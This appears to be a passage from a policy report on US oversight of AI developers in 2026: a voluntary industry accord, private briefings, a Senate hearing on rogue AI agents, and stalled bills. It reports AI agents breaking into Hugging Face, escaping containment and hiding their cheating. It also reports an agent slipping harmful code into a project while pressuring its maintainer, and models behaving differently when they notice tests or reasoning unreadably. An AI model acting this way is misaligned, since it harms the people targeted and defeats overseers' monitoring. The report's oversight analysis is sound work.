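4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors. It also has to make sure that the company fixes what they find.

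The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

The first step goes further than the testing programme in that it applies during training. A company that followed it would have had to monitor a model like OpenAI's prototype even if it had no plan to release the model. The clause on unintended access closely matches what happened at Hugging Face.

The steps are weaker on disclosure. The reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers includes sending them to a government agency. A board committee that learned of a serious failure could decide to tell nobody. The accord also has no penalties or timetable, according to *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking some of the measures in some form or had previously promised them.

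One sentence reads, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Six of the most important companies in the industry signed on to the idea that such rules might make sense, and a legislator could quote that back to them. The sentence does not oblige anyone to support a law, and the companies agreed to follow the steps whether or not one passed.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other", since their businesses were at stake if something went wrong. Rivals have a motive to expose each other's failures but may lack the means. Hugging Face could not tell which model had attacked it, even with a record of the intrusion on its own servers, and a competitor without that record would know less.

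Trump also spoke of a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise". Rugaber and colleagues took this to mean he would name about ten people, while the Straits Times reported that he was only considering a ten-person board. He gave no names. He promised to consult the industry and, within days, choose an official to oversee the agreement.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 generally requires advisory groups with members from outside government to hold open meetings and keep minutes, though it has exceptions. The law might apply to Trump's committee if it advised him and included outsiders, but it would not apply if all the members were officials.

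Trump also signed an executive order the same day he signed the Joint Commitment. The order, which does bind federal agencies, tells them to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

### Where the text came from

The idea for the accord came from Mark Zuckerberg, according to Gold's *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (2026), published by the news outlet Semafor. On 24 September, Trump gave a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The News International's *Inside Trump's Xi dinner* (2026) listed Zuckerberg, Altman, Musk, Huang, Pichai and Bezos among the guests. Zuckerberg sat next to Speaker Johnson, and the accord grew out of their conversation.

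Zuckerberg then talked to Huang about principles the executives could bring to the president. He circulated a draft in advance, and Huang encouraged other guests to back it. One source gave Semafor this account, and two others confirmed it. Politico separately confirmed it with five people familiar with the meeting, who described Zuckerberg as the chief architect. Two of them said Huang and administration officials helped shape the text. Stan, who relayed both reports, noted that Meta declined to comment to Politico.

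A company subject to the promises probably wrote the first version of them. The sources are anonymous, and people who attend a successful meeting may exaggerate their friends' part in it. But two newsrooms each had several sources, which is fairly good evidence, and Zuckerberg himself said on the driveway that the leaders had drafted a list of principles.

That doesn't make the promises bad. Companies know which controls they can run, and a government draft might have asked for something unworkable. But a company drafting rules for itself is unlikely to volunteer a fine, a deadline or a duty to give the audit to a regulator, and the Joint Commitment has none of these.

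The people involved also disagreed about how much the accord had settled. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took to mean that he considered the matter finished. Amodei called the accord "a start" and said that how to deal with the technology's risks was still under discussion. Zuckerberg also described it as a start and said it would not be the only thing the industry ever did.

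### Why officials meet companies in private

There are good reasons to keep some of these conversations closed. The agent that attacked Hugging Face used a "zero-day" flaw, a software weakness that the maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. Explaining such a flaw at a public hearing before it is fixed would tell hackers where to look, but a company can explain it safely in a senator's office. Altman said he had come to discuss OpenAI's upcoming models, which the company also would not describe in detail where Google and Anthropic could listen.

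People may also speak more honestly in private. An executive who says in public "we don't know why it did that" can expect the quote to appear in headlines and perhaps in a lawsuit. The admission is less risky in private, where a senator can also ask a basic question without looking foolish on television. This matters in Congress, which closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and has since relied on other sources of technical advice.

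The Joint Commitment also came quickly. It was signed five days after the state dinner, while Schumer's forums took nearly three months and the roadmap took another five months. If the next attack might be weeks away, a weak promise now could be worth more than a strong law in two years, provided that the promise changes what companies do and does not make the law less likely.

The candour argument depends on whether officials can tell when a company is being candid. Hearings are transcribed, so an engineer, a journalist or a former employee can read the testimony and point out an error, whereas an error in a private meeting may never reach anyone who would recognise it. On the day of the lunch, according to Basu, the New York Times revealed that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' systems.

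A senator who meets privately with an AI executive has little beyond trust to rely on, because the federal law against false statements probably doesn't cover an informal conversation with one senator. The law makes it a crime to lie knowingly to executive branch officials about a matter within their jurisdiction, but in Congress it applies mainly to administrative paperwork and investigations carried out under a committee's authority. This is no reason to think that Altman misled anyone.

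Access is also very uneven. Casar, Ramirez and their House colleagues had to write to Speaker Johnson to ask that the heads of AI companies answer questions under oath, while Zuckerberg sat beside Johnson at dinner. Schumer's forums had at least some seats for the researchers who study agents, the companies whose systems the agents broke into and the unions whose members worry about their jobs. None of these groups appears among the reported signatories or principal guests at the lunch.

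Some companies also had better access than others. Semafor reported in May that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks had persuaded the White House to call off an executive order that would have created some oversight of powerful new models. One of Semafor's sources said OpenAI supported the order. In June, Trump signed a postponed AI order with a shorter period of early access than in earlier drafts. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the private appeals had some effect on the order's content.

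In August, Trump telephoned Zuckerberg about a proposed national AI regulator, and Zuckerberg raised objections. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), drawing on Business Insider, reported that he argued for appointees who shared the president's light-touch approach, but did not ask Trump to drop the plan. The call did not end the proposal, which was still under consideration in early September. But Zuckerberg was able to comment on the regulator before the public had heard the details, an opportunity few critics of the industry get.

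Several of these problems are fairly easy to fix. An official can meet a company in private and still publish the date, attendees, subjects and any promises made. Schumer's written statements show that a closed meeting can give outsiders something to check without exposing trade secrets.

### Did the July talks and the lunch amount to oversight?

Oversight should yield information, include some power to compel answers, carry consequences and lead to follow-up. The July talks may have yielded useful information, since an Intelligence Committee member can compare what a company reports with classified material, which no journalist can do. But Altman said the hack was a small part of his conversations on 29 July, and the public has no way to know whether any senator learned something important about it.

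The senators who met Altman could not make him answer. Warner and Warnock belonged to the minority party, and Moreno could not issue a subpoena by himself. Altman met senators privately in July but declined to testify publicly in September. No one has reported any penalty or loss of business resulting from what was said in the talks. Senators of both parties sent OpenAI questions by letter in September, after further incidents had come to light. Senator Blumenthal was still asking that month for a full list of the times OpenAI's agents had escaped containment. A thorough briefing in July might have made that request unnecessary, at least for the senators who received one.

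The September lunch produced more. Anyone can now read what six companies promised and ask, for example, who a company's external auditor is. Scribner and colleagues report that Johnson called the accord a statement of principles that "sets forth expectations", and by that modest standard it succeeded. However, it yielded little information about the attacks, and the results of the promised audits would reach company boards before anyone in government.

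The companies were free to refuse the accord, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch but declined to sign. Trump had also given up much of his bargaining power that day, before the accord was public, by promising never to "stifle" the technology and rejecting calls for guardrails. A president who wants a strong voluntary promise would normally hint at the consequences of not getting one. Trump did say that companies would put themselves at risk if something went wrong, but that risk depends on customers, investors and courts, who would first have to find out that a company had broken its promise.

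With follow-up, the lunch could still have counted as oversight. An official with a small staff could ask each company to show that all four layers existed, and report publicly on the answers. Trump assigned the follow-up to a committee and an official he had not yet named.

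## What did the Senate hearing on AI agent attacks achieve?

On 30 September, the day after the White House lunch, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, chaired it. Members of Congress had spent two months writing to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the companies had not answered many of their questions. A hearing was a chance to ask again in public and get answers under oath.

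### Two months of letters

Members of Congress had started asking about the breach within days of OpenAI's announcement. Senator Maria Cantwell raised it in late July at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing, where she also discussed the need for a strong federal system for testing AI. On 31 July, Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, wrote to OpenAI to ask for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They were worried that OpenAI had apparently failed to spot the attack while it was happening. Ogles could have called a hearing instead of asking for a briefing, which is usually private.

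The letter of 10 August to OpenAI had 29 signatories, who included all 22 Democrats who signed the letter to Anthropic the same day. Rozen (2026) reported in *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* that Trump had complained three days earlier that Congress wanted to regulate the industry "out of business".

Some of the questions were technically well informed. Anthropic had attributed its incidents mainly to an operational mistake, because its models' written reasoning suggested that they thought the internet was simulated. In the letter published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), the Democrats pointed out that Anthropic's own research had found that such reasoning often omits what influences a model's behavior. They asked whether the company had checked the models' belief in other ways, such as by studying their internal activity or repeating the test with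 changes.

Anthropic replied on 24 August, the day of the deadline. According to Casar (2026), it described follow-up experiments but said very little about their results. It did not say how often in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised limits, or whether it had told any government about such cases. It also did not fully explain which models and dates its review of 141,006 test runs covered. Without those details, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how reassuring it is that the review found only six bad runs.

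OpenAI also replied. Neither company released its logs, and Casar called both replies insufficient, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). He set a new deadline of 15 September but had no power to enforce it.

The companies had some reason to hold back the logs, since a complete record of a successful attack could teach others how to repeat it and might contain the victim's data. But a company could keep the sensitive parts from the public and still show them to congressional staff in confidence. It is harder to see why Anthropic could not give a simple count of incidents.

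On 8 September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced that he was resigning because he thought both companies were acting irresponsibly. His post spread widely, and two days later senators of both parties were publicly demanding information from OpenAI. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Hawley had opened an investigation and wanted OpenAI to answer 16 questions and provide a wide range of documents by 1 October. He called OpenAI's conduct of the test "reckless" and complained that its August report "redacted many important details". According to Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, he also thought the outside investigators had seen too little of what led to the attack and what followed.

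Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had sent OpenAI seven questions to answer by 24 September. The letter from his office covered both the breach and GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI had released on 3 September. OpenAI had described Astra as "less monitorable" than earlier models, and Blumenthal asked why it had released the model anyway. A third senator, the Democrat Chris Van Hollen, told Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information they needed to assess OpenAI's models, according to WGAU's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). OpenAI referred reporters to its published report, which Hawley had just criticised.

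Hawley's letter carried more weight than the others because he belonged to the majority and chaired a subcommittee, so he could hold a hearing and begin the process of issuing a subpoena.

### Why Altman did not testify

Hawley said that Altman had declined his invitation. An OpenAI spokesperson said the invitation had arrived only on the Friday before, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). That gave Altman five days' notice, and he was due to speak at OpenAI's developer conference on the Tuesday. The spokesperson also said the company had held "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" with members of both parties.

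Five days is short notice for a chief executive, but it does not explain why nobody else from OpenAI testified. The company had engineers who presumably knew more about the July breach than Altman did. A House committee that wanted to know how Chinese hackers had used Anthropic's AI invited Amodei about three weeks ahead, according to the Washington Examiner's *House committee invites Anthropic CEO to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025). Anthropic instead sent Logan Graham, who led the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities.

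Altman had been a more willing witness in May 2023, when he testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on which Hawley was the senior Republican. He proposed a new agency with the power to license the most capable AI systems and revoke those licences. He also wanted independent audits and safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape "into the wild". Two years later, at another Senate hearing, he said that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous".

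By September 2026 OpenAI was asking for mandatory rules again. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reported that the company had emailed congressional offices on 9 September, urging them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation". So Altman's absence is not good evidence that he opposed a law. But his legal position had changed since 2023, when he was discussing dangers that had not yet happened. By the end of September 2026 OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, and a nonprofit had sued over it the day before the hearing. Anything Altman said under oath could have been used in that case.

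### What a subpoena would have taken

Senate rules allow committees and subcommittees to issue subpoenas, and each committee sets its own conditions for doing so. In recent Congresses, the Homeland Security Committee has let a subcommittee chairman issue one if the senior minority member agrees. If that member objects, a majority of the subcommittee can approve it. The chairman must also notify the leaders of the full committee.

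Hawley might well have had the agreement he needed. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, said at the hearing that Congress could not rely on voluntary commitments alone. A vote would have been less certain, because the other Republicans mostly stayed close to Trump's position on AI.

Enforcement is harder because it starts with a vote of the whole Senate, either to seek prosecution by the Justice Department or to seek a court order to comply. The maximum penalty for contempt of Congress is a year in prison. A judge can keep increasing the penalty for disobeying a court order until the witness complies. Either way, Hawley would have needed the Republican leadership to allow a vote against a company whose president had just signed an accord with Trump.

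Going to court has worked before, though it took most of a year even with a unanimous Senate vote. In October 2015 another subcommittee of the same committee subpoenaed Carl Ferrer, the head of the advertising website Backpage, in an investigation into sex trafficking. Ferrer did not produce the documents or attend the hearing. The Senate voted 96 to 0 in March 2016 to enforce the subpoena in court, and a judge ordered him to hand over the documents that August.

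A subpoena for OpenAI's records would probably have been more useful than one for Altman. Altman could refuse to answer questions that might incriminate him, but OpenAI could not withhold its documents on that ground. Internal messages from May and June would also show what staff knew about the early warnings at the time, which Altman might not remember or might never have known.

Hawley does not appear to have sought a subpoena before the hearing. He had given OpenAI until 1 October, the day after the hearing, to produce documents, so the company was not yet late. He had therefore scheduled the hearing before he could expect the documents that would have helped senators decide what to ask. If he had waited a few weeks, he could have used OpenAI's answers or shown that it had failed to give any. But Congress would then have been away campaigning for the midterms, and the hearing might have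 received little attention.

### What the witnesses told the senators

The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) lists five witnesses, none of whom worked for an AI developer. Liu reported that Painter of METR described the July breach and the agents' efforts to hide their cheating. METR had already published these findings in August, in a long technical report that most senators had probably not read.

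Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for what he called "scheming", or knowingly deceiving people while pursuing some other goal. He testified that models were becoming capable faster than researchers were learning to monitor and control them. He thought AI companies could develop fully automated AI researchers within two years. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that models are also getting better at noticing when they are being tested. A model that can recognise a test may behave well during it and differently afterwards.

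Hobbhahn wanted Congress to require "embedded evaluations", in which independent researchers get the same access as employees and test a model throughout its development. Apollo does this kind of work, so it could gain from such a law. But a test timed to release would have missed OpenAI's prototype, and it is hard to see how else anyone could check a model like that.

He also asked Congress to preserve a readable "chain of thought", the written reasoning a model produces as it works. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how far AI systems were from communicating in a form people could not clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn said. Researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason partly in a non-English form they could not fully understand. Another model could perhaps be trained to translate, but Hobbhahn called that "a very brittle solution".

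This was one of the most useful exchanges of the afternoon. METR relied largely on the agents' written reasoning to learn why they attacked Hugging Face. If the next group of agents reasons in a form nobody can read, investigators may know what the agents did but not why. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide, as the House Democrats had told Anthropic, but investigators would be considerably worse off without it.

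Courts could already apply some civil law to AI developers, and Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm wanted Congress to add to it. Among other things, he proposed letting victims of AI agent attacks sue developers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The Act already lets some victims sue, but Congress wrote it to cover people who break into computers on purpose.

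Ohm also recommended strict liability where agents cause death, serious injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a victim must show that the product caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. This would give developers a strong reason to prevent the worst accidents. The rule probably would not have covered the July breach, which injured nobody and did not hit a power station or hospital.

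Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems from hackers, was more concerned about people who use AI to attack. He described an attempted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system pointed the attacker towards the network that controls the utility's equipment and quickly tried thousands of password combinations, but the attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette said AI was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry" for attacks on industrial systems, though not necessarily creating new kinds of attack.

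He told the senators that many smaller American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks properly. He asked for updated laws on sharing threat information and a clearer federal contact for utilities under attack. These modest requests would help whether or not a person had intended the attack.

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, partly in protest, and now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts how AI will develop. He said AI already wrote almost all the code at the leading companies, and that future groups of agents could be hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. He worried most that companies would put AI systems in charge of building their successors, with less and less human supervision.

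Kokotajlo first recommended that companies disclose their incident logs, how much computing power they devote to safety research, and information that would help outsiders predict how quickly AI will improve. He also suggested limiting the resources that companies put into improving their models, which would be difficult to pass in a Congress worried about China. The disclosure rules would be much easier to defend, and they would have given the House Democrats some of what they failed to get by letter.

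### What the hearing added to the public record

The hearing produced disappointingly few new facts about the attacks. Kim worried that nobody in government knew how many incidents there had been, because companies might never report some of them, and no witness could tell him the number. Even METR had seen only what fell within the scope it had agreed with OpenAI. The table shows how well the witness list matched questions members of Congress had already asked in writing.

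| Question | Who had asked it | Could a witness answer? |
|---|---|---|
| How often in the past year did an agent used inside the company exceed its limits? | Casar and colleagues | No |
| When did the safety committee of OpenAI's board learn of the breaches? | Blumenthal | No |
| Why did OpenAI release a model that it knew was harder to monitor? | Blumenthal | No |
| Did OpenAI restrict what METR could see? | Blumenthal | Partly, as Painter runs METR |
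| Who is liable when an AI agent attacks someone? | Hawley | Yes, as far as the law is settled |

Kim's worry turned out to be reasonable, as OpenAI disclosed four more incidents about two weeks later.

The hearing did better at getting expert evidence in front of senators. LaCasse reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had arranged a closed briefing for mid-September with Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the breach, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, so some senators could already have heard similar warnings. But the witnesses at the hearing testified under oath and in public. OpenAI can now dispute what Painter or Hobbhahn said, and a senator who votes against a monitoring rule cannot easily claim that nobody explained the problem.

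### What researchers have found about hearings

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways for Congress to supervise government agencies. In a "police patrol", members look through a sample of an agency's work for problems. With a "fire alarm", Congress sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine what an agency does, and members step in when someone complains. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members prefer alarms because patrols take a lot of time and mostly turn up things that no voter cares about.

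The argument is theoretical and supported by examples rather than a statistical test, but it describes 2026 quite well. Members wrote a burst of letters after OpenAI's announcement in July, and another after the German wiki was discovered and Coxon resigned. In between, nobody in Congress seems to have regularly checked what AI agents were doing.

The approach depends on somebody noticing the problem. People can use freedom of information laws against a federal agency, and an agency usually has to publish a proposed rule before adopting it. Outsiders have no comparable rights against OpenAI. Even the organisations the agents broke into did not always notice, or know whose model was responsible. Congress was relying on outsiders to report problems but had not given them a way to detect them. Kokotajlo's proposal to make companies disclose incident logs would provide one.

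Politicians can also use hearings to "grandstand", which Ju Yeon Park (2021) defined as sending a political message instead of gathering information. Park studied 12,820 House committee hearings held between 1997 and 2016 to find out when members do this. People recruited online judged a sample of statements, and Park used their judgments to train a computer model that scored the rest. She argued that members grandstand when they have little power to legislate. The minority party grandstanded more when the other party held both the White House and Congress, as the Republicans did in 2026.

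Park's study covers the House, so it can only suggest what to expect in the Senate. By her reasoning, the Democrats had the most reason to grandstand on 30 September, but Hawley was in a similar position. He chaired the subcommittee but lacked the support of his own party's leaders, and a subcommittee on disaster management is unlikely to write the country's AI law. He used much of the hearing to promote a liability bill he had announced the day before. Several of his Republican colleagues spent their time on competition with China.

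Gallego was trying to learn something when he asked about unreadable reasoning. So was Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, when she asked about incident reporting and how open the industry was. Grandstanding can also be useful. Few voters were thinking about AI agents that autumn, and a senator who gets angry about them on television may do more to change that than one who asks a careful technical question.

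A chairman can also shape what a committee learns by choosing who testifies. Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You (2023) studied 74,082 congressional hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. They found that some types of witnesses provided more analytical information than others, and that partisan considerations affected whom committees invited.

Three of Hawley's five witnesses came from organisations founded out of concern about advanced AI. LaCasse reported that the witnesses mostly agreed developers would lose control of their most advanced systems. Some AI researchers reject that forecast, and one of them could have pressed Hobbhahn and Kokotajlo on how confident they were in their timelines. Altman's refusal made the panel more one-sided than Hawley had planned, so OpenAI is partly responsible for the imbalance. Painter's account of July, at least, does not depend on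 any forecast.

### What a fuller investigation would involve

On the eve of the hearing, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, published a guide for members of Congress who wanted to go further. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, Toh (2026) argued that the government should evaluate "systemic failures" with the aim of meaningful regulation, which is a broader task than finding out what went wrong at OpenAI in July.

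The failures were probably systemic. The letters to the companies also mention tests by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. On 4 August the institute revealed that agents using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had interfered with real accounts, people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 reportedly tried to slip harmful code into a public software project and used fake online profiles to pressure the person in charge of it. Agents had therefore misbehaved in tests run by OpenAI, by the private firm Irregular and by a government institute that sells no products. An inquiry that looked only at OpenAI might blame one company's carelessness for a problem with how the whole field tests its models.

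Such an inquiry would need staff who could read the logs and enough time to compare them across companies. An ordinary subcommittee has few people to spare. Even before the attacks, Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, called for a House select committee on AI with its own staff and the ability to put witnesses under oath in public (Lieu, 2025). In September 2026, House Democrats were preparing to create one with subpoena power if they won the chamber in November, and their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, was reportedly open to it.

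Democrats on the committees that already deal with AI could resist a new select committee because it would take some of their work. A select committee often cannot send bills to the floor, so even after an excellent investigation, it might have to hand its findings to the committees whose work it had taken. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposed a committee shared by the House and Senate, which could avoid two competing inquiries but would require both chambers to agree to set it up.

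### After the hearing

OpenAI's deadline for answering Hawley passed the next day. If the company sent him the documents, he does not seem to have made them public, and he has not announced a penalty for withholding them. He did announce plans for his liability bill with the Democrat Chris Murphy, but he had decided on it before he heard the witnesses, and it imposes nothing on OpenAI until it becomes law.

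In September 2025, after a hearing on the harm AI chatbots could do to children, Hawley extended an investigation of Meta to other companies and demanded their internal policies, according to the Office of Sen. Hawley's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). He could follow up this hearing in a similar way, without passing a law. He could publish what OpenAI sent him and list what it left out, invite Altman again with a month's notice, and ask Kim to agree to a subpoena for the records if the company still refused to provide them.

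Congress had also considered the danger before the summer's attacks, at a House hearing on AI and hacking in December 2025. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* (2025) concluded after that hearing that members could see the danger but did not know what to do about it. By October 2026, witnesses had at least given Congress several specific proposals, including embedded evaluations, readable reasoning, incident logs and strict liability. The next step was to put them into a bill that could pass.

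## What happened to the bills that would bind AI developers?

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026. Any that have not become law when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to start again.

### Where the bills stood in December

After the elections of 3 November, Congress returned for a "lame duck" session, in which members who have lost their seats can still vote. The most visible result on AI safety was a new House caucus. Wheatley (2026), in *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*, reported that 26 members, including seven Republicans, launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on 19 November and cited the Hugging Face breach as a reason. George Whitesides, a California Democrat and a co-chair, wants the caucus to refine and endorse bills, but it is an informal group and cannot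 send a bill to the floor. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), published on 4 December, still described preventing those harms as an aim, as its title suggests.

The annual defence bill offered another route. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, so members try to attach proposals that would struggle to pass alone. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The bill was still pending on 17 November, when *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) urged members to keep new export controls on AI chips out of it. Those controls would determine who can buy American chips, but would not require developers to contain their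 agents or report an escape.

The table lists the main proposals. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that none had enough support to advance and that new ones kept appearing.

| Proposal | What it would do | Furthest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Warner's AI Safety Board | Set enforceable standards and get early access to models | Cruz blocked passage without a vote on 29 September |
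| Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar's bill on catastrophic risk | Impose a duty of care and let the government test models | Talks stalled in late September with no agreed text |
| Hawley and Murphy's liability bill | Make developers and operators liable for hacking by agents | Sponsors introduced it |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill | Set up a testing programme in the Energy Department | Sponsors pressed for a vote in September |
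| Obernolte and Trahan's House bill | Require public safety plans and override some state laws for three years | Sponsors introduced it |
| Lieu and Moran's House bill | Require a "kill switch" and let Homeland Security order a shutdown | Sponsors introduced it |
| Kennedy's Senate bill | Require a kill switch that companies control | Kennedy planned to seek passage without a vote on 16 September |

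Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, thought his bill was the only one with a chance in the near term. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably in the lame-duck session too. Bernie Sanders wanted to go much further than anyone listed in the table and ban superintelligence, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

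### Warner's request and Cruz's objection

Senator Mark Warner was due to introduce the Secure AI Development Act on 21 July, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). OpenAI admitted the same day that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which nobody outside the company had known when Warner made his plan. The bill would have required developers to give the National Security Agency a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, at least 21 days before release. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* puts the fine for failing to comply at no less than $100,000 a day. Incident reporting would have been voluntary.

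Two months later Warner introduced a different bill in the Senate, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) sets out its terms. An AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department would write enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to implement safety plans and give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before releasing it. After a safety or security incident, a developer would have 30 days to report it, but only 72 hours if national security was under imminent threat.

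Warner first planned to ask for passage on 24 September, according to *Warner says AI safety can't wait* (Belmore, 2026). On 29 September, the day of the White House lunch, he asked for unanimous consent, which passes a measure without a vote unless a senator objects. The Democrats Brian Schatz and Andy Kim spoke in support. Warner said he had not met a senator of either party who thought the Senate could stand still. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected.

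Cruz said the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He wanted any federal standard to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork" of state laws, which he evidently thought Warner's bill did not do adequately. He described AI as an economic and ideological race with China. He also objected to the method, saying Congress must not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner".

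That last complaint was fair, because unanimous consent allows no amendments and no recorded vote, and Warner's bill did not yet have a number. But Cruz was also negotiating his own bill, and two weeks earlier its sponsors had not made the details public.

Senators normally use unanimous consent for bills nobody opposes. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported that two of Warner's other bills, on healthcare cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate at about the same time. A senator who uses unanimous consent for a disputed bill usually expects an objection and wants the objector's name on record. Warner had a reason to want this because he was running for re-election with AI as a central theme. He also had few other options, because a member of the minority cannot schedule a vote.

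His bill would have improved on the existing arrangements in some ways, but it would have only partly addressed the July breach. The 45-day rule, like any test timed to a model's release, would have missed OpenAI's prototype. The reporting rule would have added little in that case, since OpenAI went public within days of finding the evidence. It might have mattered more for the Medicare breach, which Australia didn't hear about for months, but much would depend on whether the 30 days ran from the incident or from its discovery by the company. A deadline that starts at discovery doesn't prevent long delays when a company takes months to notice an incident, as OpenAI did with two of those it disclosed in October.

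### Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar

The bill with the best prospects had more powerful sponsors. Cruz was working on it with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota. A Senate aide and a lobbyist described the draft to Reuters, and Ya Libnan ran the story as *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

The central idea was a "duty of care", which would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could ask a company to prove it was taking these steps and send government auditors to test its products. If the government wanted to block the release of a model it thought unsafe, federal courts would be involved, and the company could contest the decision there. Cruz presumably had this role for judges in mind.

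Unlike a test timed to a model's release, a duty of care can apply to everything a developer does, including experiments inside the laboratory, if Congress writes it that way. Its weakness is that nobody has defined "reasonable", so companies cannot plan around it. Reuters could not find out what would count. Courts could define the term case by case, as they do for negligence, but that takes years.

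Senate talks on a bipartisan AI safety bill went from hopeful to stalled in under three weeks. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. By the next day, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) had reported a dispute over how far the bill should go. On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar both confirmed that the talks were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, adding, "I'm frustrated by that" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

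### Hawley's two approaches

Senator Josh Hawley wanted AI to be tested before release and wanted to allow lawsuits when it causes harm. In a Washington Post article on 29 September, he called for mandatory pre-deployment testing on national security grounds. His bill with Senator Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for risks including loss of control. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted to make sure it continued. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators urged congressional leaders to hold a vote.

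By 1 October Hawley had also introduced the liability bill with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that it would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. Hawley said developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. In the House, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

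In law, a reckless person knows about a serious risk and takes it anyway. Recklessness is easier to prove than intent, the obstacle Paul Ohm had described to Hawley's subcommittee. In a case like the July breach, a victim could point to the warnings that OpenAI's staff had in May and June. The victim would still have a harder case than under strict liability, which Ohm had recommended, because they would need to show what the company knew. Most of that evidence is in the company's own files, though a court can order the company to hand them over.

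Liability also needs no new agency, which ought to appeal to Republicans who dislike regulators. But it works only if companies fear being sued and someone can trace an attack to the company responsible. Hugging Face could not do that until OpenAI came forward.

### Five places where a bill can stop

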